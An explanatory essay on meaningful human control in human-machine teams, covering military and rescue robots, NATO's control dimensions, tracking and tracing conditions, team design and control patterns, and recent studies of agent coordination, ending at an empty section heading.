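# Meaningful human control in human-machine teams that change over time

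## What a human-machine team is and what makes human control meaningful

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one machine that work toward a shared goal, each depending on what the other does. Soldiers form such teams with search robots, doctors with diagnostic software, drivers with partly automated cars, and programmers with software agents. Meaningful human control means that people can make informed choices in time to influence what a system does, and that they can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and has since spread to medicine, driving and recruitment.

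Human-machine teams change over time, and so does human control over them. People work with a machine differently after a year than after a week, and the machine may learn during use or receive new software. The division of work and authority shifts with these changes, so a team that was under meaningful human control when it was approved may not be a year later.

### Tools and teammates

A tool does only what its user tells it to do. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, give the example of the armed drones that the United States flew after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Remote operators steered these drones, which did nothing without an explicit instruction. Many people objected to them on ethical grounds, but it was clear that a human decided when to fire. Human control is less clear when a machine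 acts on its own initiative, yet armed forces have practical reasons for wanting such machines. Radio links fail indoors and enemies jam them, a hypersonic missile leaves no time for remote control, and a swarm of robots would need too many operators.

To be a teammate, a machine must act on its own initiative, and it and the person must also depend on each other to do their parts. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, uses coactive design, a method for engineering joint work between people and machines, to describe what this requires. Each partner needs to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do, direct it when trouble is coming, and take over some of its tasks. The machine is still not the person's equal. Van Diggelen and colleagues reserve every moral decision (a decision that affects human values such as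 life, safety or privacy) for the human members of the team.

One example of a human-machine team is an operator working with a search robot after an explosion has damaged a block of flats. Nobody knows yet whether the explosion was an accident or an attack. The operator stands outside and sends in the unarmed, four-legged robot to look for survivors. The robot walks, avoids obstacles and flags possible victims by itself, while the operator can set limits beforehand, watch the camera feed, redirect the robot or steer it by hand. The operator cannot see into the building without the robot, and is the only team member who can judge which of two injured people the rescuers should reach first.

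The setting is a reduced version of one that van Diggelen and colleagues built in virtual reality, with teams of three soldiers and five robots. Eight soldiers walked through the virtual reality version on a treadmill. Several said that control mattered to them but they did not want extra work, such as approving many of the robot's actions. They also said that not knowing what the robot was doing out of sight weakened their sense of control. It is hard to address both complaints, because the obvious remedy for the second is more communication, which can add work. Eight people in one early simulation can't show how common this problem is, but it is a real one for anyone who designs such a team.

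### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The organisation Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" in the debate on weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Its principle was that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. In 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The term appealed partly because it set a higher standard than the older idea of keeping a human "in the loop".

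A person in the loop may contribute very little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) mention someone whose whole task is to press a button whenever a light goes on. That person is part of the causal chain but has neither the information nor the options to influence what matters. Another person may make a large causal difference and still misjudge what the machine can do. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a government that designates someone as responsible without providing these conditions treats that person unfairly, and courts may not convict.

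Under "nominal human control", a person is formally in charge, often because a policy requires one, but lacks the time, understanding or means to affect the outcome. Boardman and McNeish use the term in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, as do diplomats in the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. When something goes wrong, that person becomes what M. C. Elish called a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a faulty design much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe an automated car that unexpectedly hands full control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has no time to understand the situation and so never actually has control.

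People do not need to be at the controls all the time. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, in which people set instructions, limits or goals before the machine acts, from real-time control, which they exercise while it acts. The search operator uses prior control by forbidding the robot to enter occupied bedrooms, and real-time control by taking over when the robot finds two victims at once. Prior control leaves time to think but relies on a forecast of the situation, while real-time control can draw on the facts but may not leave enough time to consider them. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore advise teams to make as many moral decisions as possible in advance and to keep real-time control for late adjustments.

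Their own strict definition of meaningful control requires that humans make all moral decisions and machines at most carry them out. They concede that the line is hard to draw. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that somebody made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship has a little more room to decide, and an unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat has a lot more. They consider it a matter of expert judgement where carrying out a decision ends and making one begins. The distinction matters for teams that change because an update can alter how much a machine decides, even though its orders stay word for word the same.

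### NATO's six dimensions

A NATO research group, HFM-330, worked on the subject for four years and adopted a working description under which humans have control if they can make informed choices early enough to influence an AI-based system, whether to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they do not. An earlier NATO team had split this ability into six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish set out. The right-hand column applies them to the search robot.

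| Dimension | What it measures | With the search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action are open to the person | The operator can reroute the robot or abandon a floor, and can do more than accept a proposed route |
| Ability to affect the system | Whether the person has the means to change its behaviour, in real time or through limits set in advance | A stop command, a working radio link, no-go areas |
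| Time | Whether the person can take in information, decide and act before it is too late | The robot pauses outside an occupied flat and does not report the visit afterwards |
| Understanding of the situation | Whether the person's picture of events is accurate enough for an informed choice | Where the robot is, who else is inside, whether the stairs will hold |
| Understanding of the system | Whether the person grasps the system's state, the quality of its information and the grounds for its recommendations | Whether "no victim" means an empty room or a blocked heat sensor |
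| Ability to predict | Whether the person can foresee how the system will behave in different circumstances | What the robot does in smoke, or when it loses the signal |

All six dimensions are matters of degree and can change, so they are useful for tracking whether a team has gone up or down on each one since approval. They do not set a minimum acceptable level, and they leave out responsibility, which needs a separate account. Boardman and McNeish report an earlier distinction between *meaningful* control, which serves law and ethics, and *effective* control, which serves military performance. The working description covers both, and a team could presumably do well on one and badly on the other.

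The group's final report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026. It sorts control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), by whom (one person or several) and by what they control (directly or indirectly). According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the main conclusion is that control belongs to a whole system of people, technology and organisations, and needs continuous attention for as long as the AI system exists. The group lists 17 possible methods, from design guidelines and measures of situation awareness to training for organisations. A "holistic bowtie model" relates the methods to one another at the level of the individual team, the organisation and society. The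 trade outlet Nordic Defence Sector reports broad agreement that control is necessary but much less on what it consists of, and says the group offers no universal solution. The group hopes the methods will be a basis for further research, so they are better read as candidates than as proven remedies.

### Tracking and tracing

While the NATO dimensions describe what a person needs, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on moral philosophy to ask what must be true of the person and machine together. They build on a theory by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person acting from a phobia or under the influence of a powerful drug fails this test, because strong reasons to act otherwise would have made no difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to decisions that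 pass through a machine and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it has a precise meaning there. Let P be the statement that there is a person in the room. A search robot tracks P if two conditionals hold:

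1. If P were false, the robot would not report a person.
2. If P were true, the robot would report one.

Both conditionals also cover cases that have not occurred, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies, apparently without error. It relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Likewise, a victim detector that responds to any warm patch could pass every test in a cold building and fail next to a radiator. The robot's behaviour must covary with reasons in the same way. If a warning of a second bomb makes the rescuers' safety more important than speed, its behaviour should change accordingly.

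*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) distinguishes this notion of control from the one in classical engineering, where control is a causal link between an operator and a device. Here, control is the degree to which the device's behaviour aligns with someone's reasons, which may be those of a designer, legislator or commander rather than the operator. People can therefore disagree about whether a system satisfies the condition simply because they disagree about whose reasons count. It also follows that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept.

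The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. That person does not have to be able to act at the critical moment. A drunk driver cannot control the car when the accident happens, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who must rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible.

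Both conditions can stop being met without any visible event. New software can change how a robot would respond to cases it has not yet encountered, and the conditionals are about those responses. The one person who understood the system may change jobs, or may understand a version that is no longer in use.

### From conditions to design

An engineer cannot do much with the instruction to track human reasons. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) translate the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work on. Although the concept began with weapons, they illustrate the properties with automated cars and with software that scores video interviews for employers.

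One property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can operate, and this domain adds the situations in which it *ought* to. Another property is that humans and machines have compatible representations of the task, their roles, and each other's limits. Otherwise, nobody may be steering a car because the driver expects the car to do it and the car is set to leave it to the driver. A further property is explicit links, in both directions, between what the machine does and what people decided. Whoever makes a morally loaded decision should be aware of their responsibility at that moment, and after any outcome an investigator should be able to find the human decisions behind it.

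The remaining property, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from Frank Flemisch and others, fits in one line:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A team member should have authority only over tasks they can perform, and responsibility only for tasks they have authority over. Machines can have ability and authority, but only humans can hold responsibility. Under this rule, control is nominal when a person keeps a high degree of responsibility after losing the ability to do the task. A sound arrangement can decay even while authority on paper stays the same. A driver with final authority over an automated car may lose awareness of the traffic and eventually, through lack of practice, lose driving skill. A manager may end up signing off on software's hiring recommendations without assessing any candidates.

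Calvert goes further towards practice with nine operational principles, drawn from work on defence, driving and healthcare. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The others tell designers to

- separate people close to the operation ("proximal") from those at a distance, such as regulators ("distal");
- consider the whole system and its parts;
- apply the concept both when designing a system and when evaluating it;
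- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear how person and machine share or trade control;
- build in redundancy;
- keep updating both the people and the technology.

The principle on updating is the most relevant one for a team that changes. Proximal updating happens through use, as the operator gains experience or the machine learns. Distal updating is a deliberate intervention from outside, such as a training course or a software release. Calvert treats both mainly as ways to improve control, but explicitly assumes this improvement for the machine that learns in service, and the paper contains no data to test that assumption.

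### Is the term too vague for law?

Several states in the United Nations expert group have complained that meaningful human control is too ambiguous to serve as a legal rule, and Boardman and McNeish cite Kwik for the same concern. The variety of official terms supports this complaint. Official documents refer to appropriate, sufficient or substantive human involvement, judgement, supervision or agency, and the British government prefers "context-appropriate human involvement". Control is also hard to verify. An inspector can detect a banned chemical in a shell, but, as van Diggelen and colleagues note, control is a relation between people, technology and context, so inspecting the weapon alone will not reveal it.

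Calvert replies that breadth is a strength, since it lets the concept cover regulators and designers as well as operators, and that the nine principles now provide the clarity it lacked. The reply is more convincing for engineers than for lawyers. Mary Cummings has proposed replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human *certification*, arguing that people make mistakes with automation and that machines do some tasks better. Calvert answers that the concept already includes certification, because the certifier is one of the people to whom outcomes can be traced. That may be true, but the critics were worried that the concept was broad enough to include rival proposals this easily.

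A more promising answer for law is to set different standards for different situations. Calvert describes a scheme by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini that uses if-then rules to determine which form of human control a weapon requires, based on its mission, where it is used and how it works. Van Diggelen and colleagues similarly favour permitting autonomy only in specified contexts, for example letting a ship's gun fire by itself at incoming missiles in open waters. A court could apply such rules, but each rule describes a system as it was when the rule was written.

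### Minutes, months and versions

A team changes on three timescales. Within *minutes*, roles switch during a task. The search robot loses its signal behind a concrete wall and continues on its earlier instructions, or the operator steers it up a broken staircase and then lets it go on alone. Over *months*, the operator learns which rooms the robot handles well, which alarms are usually false, and when it seems safe to look away. Between *versions*, the machine itself changes, for example when the manufacturer installs a new victim detector. The last two timescales are harder to tell apart if the machine learns in service, because it can change a little every day without anyone releasing a new version.

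The timescales also affect one another. An operator's ability to take over within a minute depends on what they learned over months of practice, and the next update may replace the version they practiced with.

Does control that was real at approval stay real, and which arrangements of work, checking and approval help it do so? There are good reasons to expect control either to improve or to weaken. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that people will predict a system better as they become familiar with it, which could improve control as the team develops. The soldiers in their study also expected trust to grow with experience, though slowly ("trust comes on foot but goes on horseback"). Research on automation, however, gives reasons to expect control to weaken. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that skills can fade and signatures can become routine, and *Human–machine coordination in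 mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) describes a human tendency to accept passively what an automated system proposes.

Both sides could be right, because they are largely talking about different dimensions. After a year, the search operator may predict the robot's route almost perfectly and, for that reason, no longer watch closely enough to notice the one time it goes wrong. The operator would then be better at predicting the robot but understand the situation less well. Whether they have more control than before depends on what happens in that one case and on whether the way the work is organized would prompt them to check.

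## Patterns for dividing work and decisions between people and machines

A team needs a written record of the interaction structure it had at approval, including who does which task, who decides, who checks whom, and how these roles may change. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the team has drifted from the approved arrangement. Engineers record the structure at several levels of detail, from a table of subtasks to a short description of how people steer the machine.

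### Interdependence analysis

The most detailed method comes from Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*. They object that designers usually split a job into tasks, give each task to a person or a machine, and ignore the times when one needs the other. A robot depends on others when it lacks something it needs to do an activity competently, such as skill, knowledge, time or battery power. *Interdependence* is the set of relationships that partners use to manage such gaps. The job cannot go ahead without the hard relationships. Soft ones, such as a warning that it has started to rain, are optional, but Johnson and colleagues suspect that they often separate great teams from good ones. Filling one gap can also open another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way needs a means of telling the dog where to go.

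For the analysis, designers make a table that breaks the job into subtasks and lists what each one requires. For every possible division of roles, they name a performer and one or more supporters, and give each a colour. A green performer can do the subtask alone, a yellow one is not fully reliable, an orange one has some ability but not enough, and a red one has none. For a supporter, green means that their help makes the work more efficient, yellow that it makes the work more reliable, orange that it is indispensable, and red that they cannot help.

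Designers then choose which relationships to support and work out what the partners must be able to observe, predict and direct. Johnson and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Fong, whose robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one, which a person could judge from a picture. The operator therefore had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask before going on, and the answer had to affect its route. Fong met these requirements with a handheld screen that showed the picture and a yes-or-no question.

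A small table for the search robot might look like this:

| Subtask | Performer | Supporter | What the partners need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its footing on the stairs | Robot: green | Operator: red, because the radio delay is too long to help with balance | Nothing from each other, so the walking software must be reliable |
| Tell whether a warm shape is a person | Robot: yellow | Operator: yellow, can check doubtful images | The operator sees the image (observable), the robot always asks when unsure (predictable), and the answer changes where it searches (directable) |
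| Get through a blocked door | Robot: orange, can push but not lift | Rescuer: orange, must clear the rubble | The rescuer sees where the robot is, knows it will keep still, and can order it back |
| Decide which of two injured people to reach first | Operator: orange, can judge but cannot see inside | Robot: orange, must supply the pictures | The operator sees both people and how old the pictures are, the robot waits for an answer, and the operator can send it closer to either person |

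Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams steered a simulated humanoid robot through disaster tasks over a link with a delay of at least half a second. Their team won with 52 of 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up, even though its robot fell 12 times. We can't tell from one contest how much of this result came from the method and how much from the skill of the people who invented it. The team's attempt to automate part of a task is more informative.

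The robot had to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful attempt as a script and replayed it. The robot could not check its own grip. The operator had been doing this, but the team unintentionally removed that check when it automated the steps around it. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the script with a preview of each action, and later change, repeat or skip steps. In the contest, the operator ran about ten scripts per attempt and intervened in half of them. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures.

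The team had also kept a clumsy way of moving each joint of the arm separately. The operator used it for about 1% of arm commands, yet without it three of the five hose attempts would have failed. A developer who removed rarely used controls would probably have removed this one.

Johnson and colleagues stress that the table describes a design at one point in its development and has to change as the design does. Robot builders have kept using the method. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) adds arrows to the analysis of a door-opening robot, so that designers can trace a weak component to everything that depends on it. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) bases its interfaces for programming and supervising a robot on the same principles. An important limit for meaningful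 control is that the table's colours rate ability, not permission. A future robot might be rated green for ranking injured people, and the table alone would give no reason to keep that decision with the operator.

### Team design patterns

A team design pattern describes a reusable way to divide tasks and decisions between people and machines. It gives a general answer to a recurring problem, which designers adapt to their own case. Team design patterns mark which tasks involve moral decisions. In *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues (2023) derived their patterns from concrete cases, such as a factory fire or a phone repair. Groups of about six people mapped out a team for each case with paper figures, and the researchers later generalised the maps.

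In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues draw such patterns with round figures for people, angular figures for machines, red blocks for moral tasks and blue blocks for other tasks. Their running example is a surveillance drone. Flying low allows a thorough inspection but invades the privacy of any civilians below, so choosing its height can become a moral decision.

In *human takeover*, the drone flies itself while a person watches the camera feed. When civilians appear, the person takes over and decides how high to fly. This only works if someone is watching, understands the situation and is handed control in time. People can instead make the *moral decision beforehand*, for instance by forbidding low flight over civilians, and the drone then follows that rule. Several people can share this preparation, or one person can remain able to adjust the decision until the last moment.

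In another pattern, the *machine recognises moral sensitivity* but leaves the decision to a person. The drone detects the civilians and requests instructions. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this a light form of moral agency, whereas an artificial moral agent would choose the height without consulting anyone. They consider the technology for artificial moral agents immature and the idea controversial. They used neither of these patterns in their virtual reality trial because they wanted the soldiers to encounter the dilemmas themselves.

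The recognition pattern spares a person from watching a screen for hours. However, if the machine fails to recognise a moral question, it will not refer it to the person, who may never learn that there was one. In the factory fire that van Zoelen and colleagues describe, a ground vehicle finds a victim, analyses their condition, and determines whether it can handle the situation alone. It alerts a human responder only if it cannot. But concluding that a victim needs no human help is already a decision about that person's safety, so the vehicle would not meet van Diggelen and colleagues' strict definition of meaningful control. Its designers could have it call a human for every victim, or whenever it is in any doubt. This would interrupt responders much more often, and the soldiers in the trial had said they did not want to approve a robot's every move.

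The patterns also become less reliable over time for different reasons. Takeover works less well when practice makes the person less watchful. A decision made beforehand goes out of date when the place changes, for example when a market opens under the flight path. Recognition depends on a detector, and a software update can change what the detector reacts to. The diagram of the pattern stays the same in each case, which is why van Diggelen and colleagues say that patterns support meaningful control but don't guarantee it.

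### Five control patterns

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns for how people steer the machine as a whole, rather than in single tasks. Each pattern has its own requirements.

| Control pattern | People need | The machine needs | The setting must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
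| Real-time | An accurate picture of the situation, including its moral and legal side | To follow instructions exactly | A dependable link, a manageable pace, few machines |
| Distributed real-time | A complete picture as a group, though each member may have only part of it | To follow instructions exactly | Good links between the people too |
| Prior | To foresee every morally relevant situation | To carry out a detailed plan without contact | Few surprises |
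| Goal-based | To foresee situations and how the machine will act in them | To turn a goal into actions, and to make its behaviour understandable | Few enough surprises for people to foresee the machine's choices |
| Teaming | Justified trust in the machine as a team member, and readiness to step in | To communicate, coordinate and keep track of who depends on whom | Contact when the team needs it, with silent periods in between |

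**Real-time control** is a loop in which the operator sees what is happening, instructs the machine and sees the result, as a soldier does with a small reconnaissance drone. The pattern also covers a supervisor who mostly watches and steps in when necessary. A lost signal breaks the loop within seconds and everyone notices, but the loop also breaks when a supervisor's attention fades, possibly without anyone noticing.

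In **distributed real-time control**, several people share control of a machine while it operates. A pilot and a sensor operator fly the Reaper, a large armed drone, from the same ground station, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst who may be elsewhere. None of them needs to know everything as long as the group does. This arrangement can fail when staff change, or when software replaces an analyst who also passed on information outside their formal duties.

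**Prior control** suits machines that must work out of contact. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a drone that photographs a village along a route that avoids sacred buildings. If it meets a funeral procession that nobody foresaw, they count this as a possible loss of control, even though the drone followed its instructions. Their real example is the Harpy, a weapon that circles for up to two hours in search of a radar with a specified signature and then attacks it. The time limit helps the user, who has to predict only the next two hours. If an upgrade let the weapon circle for six hours, the user would have to predict three times as far ahead, even though the orders were the same.

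In **goal-based control**, a person sets the goal and the machine chooses the actions, much as a driver gives a navigation system a destination. People need to know how the machine behaves, but not how its software works. Van Diggelen and colleagues test the pattern on the fictional "slaughterbots" of a 2017 campaign film, tiny drones that hunt a person from an uploaded photograph. They judge the system insufficiently controllable because an operator could hardly know what such a drone would do about bystanders, lookalikes or a half-hidden face. Updates threaten this pattern because a new planner may reach the same goal by different actions, while the operator still understands the old one.

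Armies have a similar problem with human subordinates, who also receive goals and choose their own methods. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two briefings that address it. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and in a back briefing they explain in detail how they will proceed. A search robot could similarly display its planned route and stopping points before it enters the building. The operator might then notice if a new version plans differently. However, a preview can't cover situations that the planner did not expect. A language model's fluent restatement of an order is also weaker evidence of what it will do than a demonstration would be.

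**Teaming** is meant for work too complex to plan in advance and too demanding to steer continuously. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe two soldiers and two robots searching a house. The robots scout ahead and alert the soldiers to a hidden compartment and a man in a closet. The soldiers investigate the compartment and arrest the man. They have less to do than under real-time control but must stay involved. They also have to build trust in the robots by working with them. This makes the pattern especially sensitive to change, because trust built with one version of the robots may carry over to the next without good reason.

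Van Diggelen and colleagues generally want a compelling reason before anyone moves down this list. They accept the usual reasons for autonomy, such as poor communication links, and also the need for radio silence. High risk and unpredictability are reasons against moving down. Van Diggelen and colleagues also warn that responsibility gets harder to assign further down the list, because more and different actors share control and indirect control gives people an opportunity to evade blame. Reasons for and against can occur together, as in the damaged block of flats, where real-time control is unreliable because concrete walls cut the signal, and prior control is unreliable because nobody knows what is inside. They hope that teaming will eventually combine the advantages of real-time and prior control.

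### The dimensions behind the patterns

The five patterns come from a larger set. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish what people control (actions, goals or joint activity), when they control it (in real time, beforehand or, as in teaming, on and off as needed) and who controls it (one person, several people, or people and machines together). With three options for each, there are 27 possible combinations.

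Some of the other 22 are already in everyday use. When a car helps its driver stay in lane, the driver and the car jointly control actions in real time. When someone at a control station directs a ship by setting waypoints, one person controls goals in real time. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that their choice of five may seem somewhat arbitrary, but say the five cover the military systems most under debate. The options also lie on a scale, since an instruction can be more or less like a goal, and "beforehand" can mean minutes or years.

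The dimensions are perhaps most useful for noticing change. Suppose the search operator used to tell the robot "check this room, then the next one" and, after an update, tells it "search the third floor". The team has moved from controlling actions to controlling a goal. The operator now needs to understand how the robot chooses its route, but may see the update only as a more convenient menu.

### Is teaming feasible yet?

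In their 2025 paper, van Diggelen and colleagues judged that meaningful control through teaming was not yet feasible. They wrote that the most advanced AI showed only elementary team behaviour and that language models were not yet good enough for human-level teaming. AI has improved a great deal since then, so their judgement needs checking against newer systems.

At the start of 2026 the evidence still supported them. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add its own feature to the same program. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent building both features. The agents could message each other, but their messages were often vague, late or wrong. Agents also broke promises about who would change what, and misjudged what their partners were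 doing.

By November newer models were doing much better, though on a different kind of test. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had coding agents write programs that play cooperative games, then paired programs from separate runs. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners have to establish a convention while they play, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points, compared with 23 for the best earlier method in the main comparison. For the card game Hanabi, the same model received a written description of conventions that human players use. Its programs scored 20.25 with a bot that follows those conventions, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

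These results are strong, but all the partners were software, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world. The programs could adapt within a game, but no language model revised them during play. The experiment therefore does not show how well a person could work with an agent that changes over months.

There is less evidence on mixed teams, and it is less encouraging. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue that people and agents can share every document and still lack a common understanding. A colleague may lose faith in a plan that stays unchanged in a shared folder, and an agent that retrieves the plan will act on it. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which language models did less than people to confirm that they had understood, and seemed to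 presume common ground instead. Lindley and colleagues base their own account on two small team studies and experience with their own software, and have not yet tested it on new cases.

Humans still do much of the coordination. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) notes that in many current collaborations, agents respond to instructions but do not actively infer what their partners intend. According to *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who work with a language model do better if they can form and revise an accurate idea of what it knows and can do.

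The verdict of van Diggelen and colleagues still looks right for morally sensitive work, but one of their reasons has weakened. A general inability to coordinate no longer rules out teaming, at least in games with clear rules and a score. However, no evidence yet justifies a person's trust when lives are at stake and there is no score. Until such evidence exists, a search team could reasonably let the robot coordinate its exploration with the operator while keeping decisions about victims under real-time or prior control.

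### Teammate or tool?

People disagree about whether machines should be teammates at all, even if teaming becomes feasible. They disagree partly about what the word "teammate" means. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by how their teams were organised and found five kinds of team. In one paper, a person and an AI checked faces at the entrance to a building, and in another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission. They conclude that the usual definitions do not separate a teammate from a "mere tool", and they doubt that findings transfer easily from one kind of team to another. However, the disagreement about responsibility is not just about definitions.

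In *Design Considerations for Future Human-AI Ecosystems*, Metcalfe and van Diggelen (2021) argue that people and machines should share authority. They reject methods that sharply divide authority according to who performs each action better, because designers cannot foresee every consequence and because people and machines keep adapting to each other. Instead, authority should be able to pass between team members while all of them share responsibility for the results, intended or not. They distinguish three kinds of delegation. Delegation by skill gives the task to the most suitable member available, delegation by rule follows an agreed play that also states who is accountable for what, and delegation by goal asks for a result and leaves the method open. In their view, delegation by skill supports shared responsibility least.

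Metcalfe and van Diggelen are right that a fixed division of tasks becomes outdated, since an update can change who is better at what. It is harder to say what it would mean for a machine to bear responsibility. A machine cannot pay damages or answer to a court, and under the rule that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopted, only humans can hold responsibility. Van Diggelen also co-wrote the later chapter that reserves all moral decisions for humans. These positions are compatible if the machine's share consists only of duties such as giving warnings and reporting errors, but Metcalfe and van Diggelen write of humans and AIs carrying responsibility together as "true partners", which suggests that the machine's share goes beyond such duties.

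*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants assigned a human more responsibility for a team's mistake when the human's partner was an AI than when it was another person. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful or careless mistake in handling loans, without being told who caused it. The difference was 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and it held even when participants imagined themselves as the human member. This runs against the common worry that people will use a machine teammate to escape blame. The effect seemed to arise because people saw the AI as less autonomous.

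The studies used imagined cases from one industry, and both versions described a team, so they do not compare calling the AI a teammate with calling it a tool. They are still evidence against the idea that blame will spread evenly across a mixed team. The extra responsibility may be fair for someone with real control, but for someone with only nominal control it is another example of the moral crumple zone.

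Others would reserve every moral decision for humans. According to Madison and colleagues, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that decisions to use force must involve human intent and that handing them to algorithms threatens human dignity. This argument is strongest for decisions to kill and gets harder to apply as the definition of a moral decision widens. Under the broad definition that van Diggelen and colleagues use, even the order in which a search robot visits rooms is a moral decision, since the person in the last room may die waiting. An operator who had to approve every turn would in effect be steering the robot by hand. The operator can instead approve a search rule in advance, but this requires foresight, which is difficult in an unpredictable building. Machines also influence decisions that humans formally make. Madison and colleagues warn that systems that process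 information and recommend actions may unintentionally limit human oversight.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known advocate of keeping machines as tools. He argues that the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate people instead of building powerful devices that people direct, and that it obscures human responsibility for what machines do. In his view, a machine can be highly automated and still give people a high level of control, as a modern camera does when it sets focus and exposure but leaves the photographer to choose the picture. Matthew Johnson and Alonso Vera, by contrast, called in 2019 for AI with "teaming intelligence". *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) recounts that they wanted teamwork to shape which capabilities developers build.

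The robotics contest offers some support for both the teammate view and the tool view. Johnson and colleagues started from the idea of a teammate, yet the features that helped them win were a movable 3D view, a preview of the arm's position, and a script that the operator could pause and edit. All of these also fit Shneiderman's view of machines as tools. But people who hold the tool view assume too easily that someone is there to direct the tool. A device that only responds to commands is of little use behind a concrete wall, and the operator needs the robot to report things nobody asked it to look for.

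The two sides might agree on most of the search robot's design and still disagree about what it should do when it finds two injured people and has no signal. Someone who regards it as a tool would have it follow a preset rule, such as returning to where it can transmit, while someone who regards it as a teammate might let it judge which person to stay with. To settle this, an approval document would need to list what the robot may start, continue or decide without asking, not just call it a "tool" or a "teammate". The list would need to be checked again whenever an update gives the robot more initiative.

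## Passing authority between human and machine during a task

Authority can change hands several times within one task, as it does between the search robot and its operator. The approved interaction structure allows these switches, but it does not ensure that a person who is handed a decision has enough time or information to make it.

### Who changes the division of work

In **adaptable automation**, the human changes the division of work during the task, for example by pressing a button to take over the steering. In **adaptive automation**, the machine changes it, as when a robot hands over the steering when it detects thick smoke. In a **mixed-initiative** arrangement, either of them can change it.

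Adaptable automation lets people anticipate a change and prepare for it. According to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), it can lead to greater trust, situational awareness and acceptance than adaptive automation. A 2021 review by Calhoun, which the committee cites, found that adaptable automation also generally did better on workload, task performance and user preference, though few studies had compared the two. But the operator has to make the change, and an overloaded operator, who would benefit most from handing over a task, may be too busy to do so.

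Adaptive automation avoids this problem. Machines that alternate between automatic and manual periods have reduced workload, kept operators more engaged and helped them retain their skills. But the operator may not anticipate the switch.

The Rotterdam fire brigade already uses robots to explore burning buildings, and firefighters mostly steer such robots by remote control. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) proposes a mixed-initiative design in which the robot recognises morally sensitive decisions and refers them to a person. The operator can also take back any decision at any time, but this safeguard only helps if the operator notices that the robot has missed a moral question.

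### The adaptive loop

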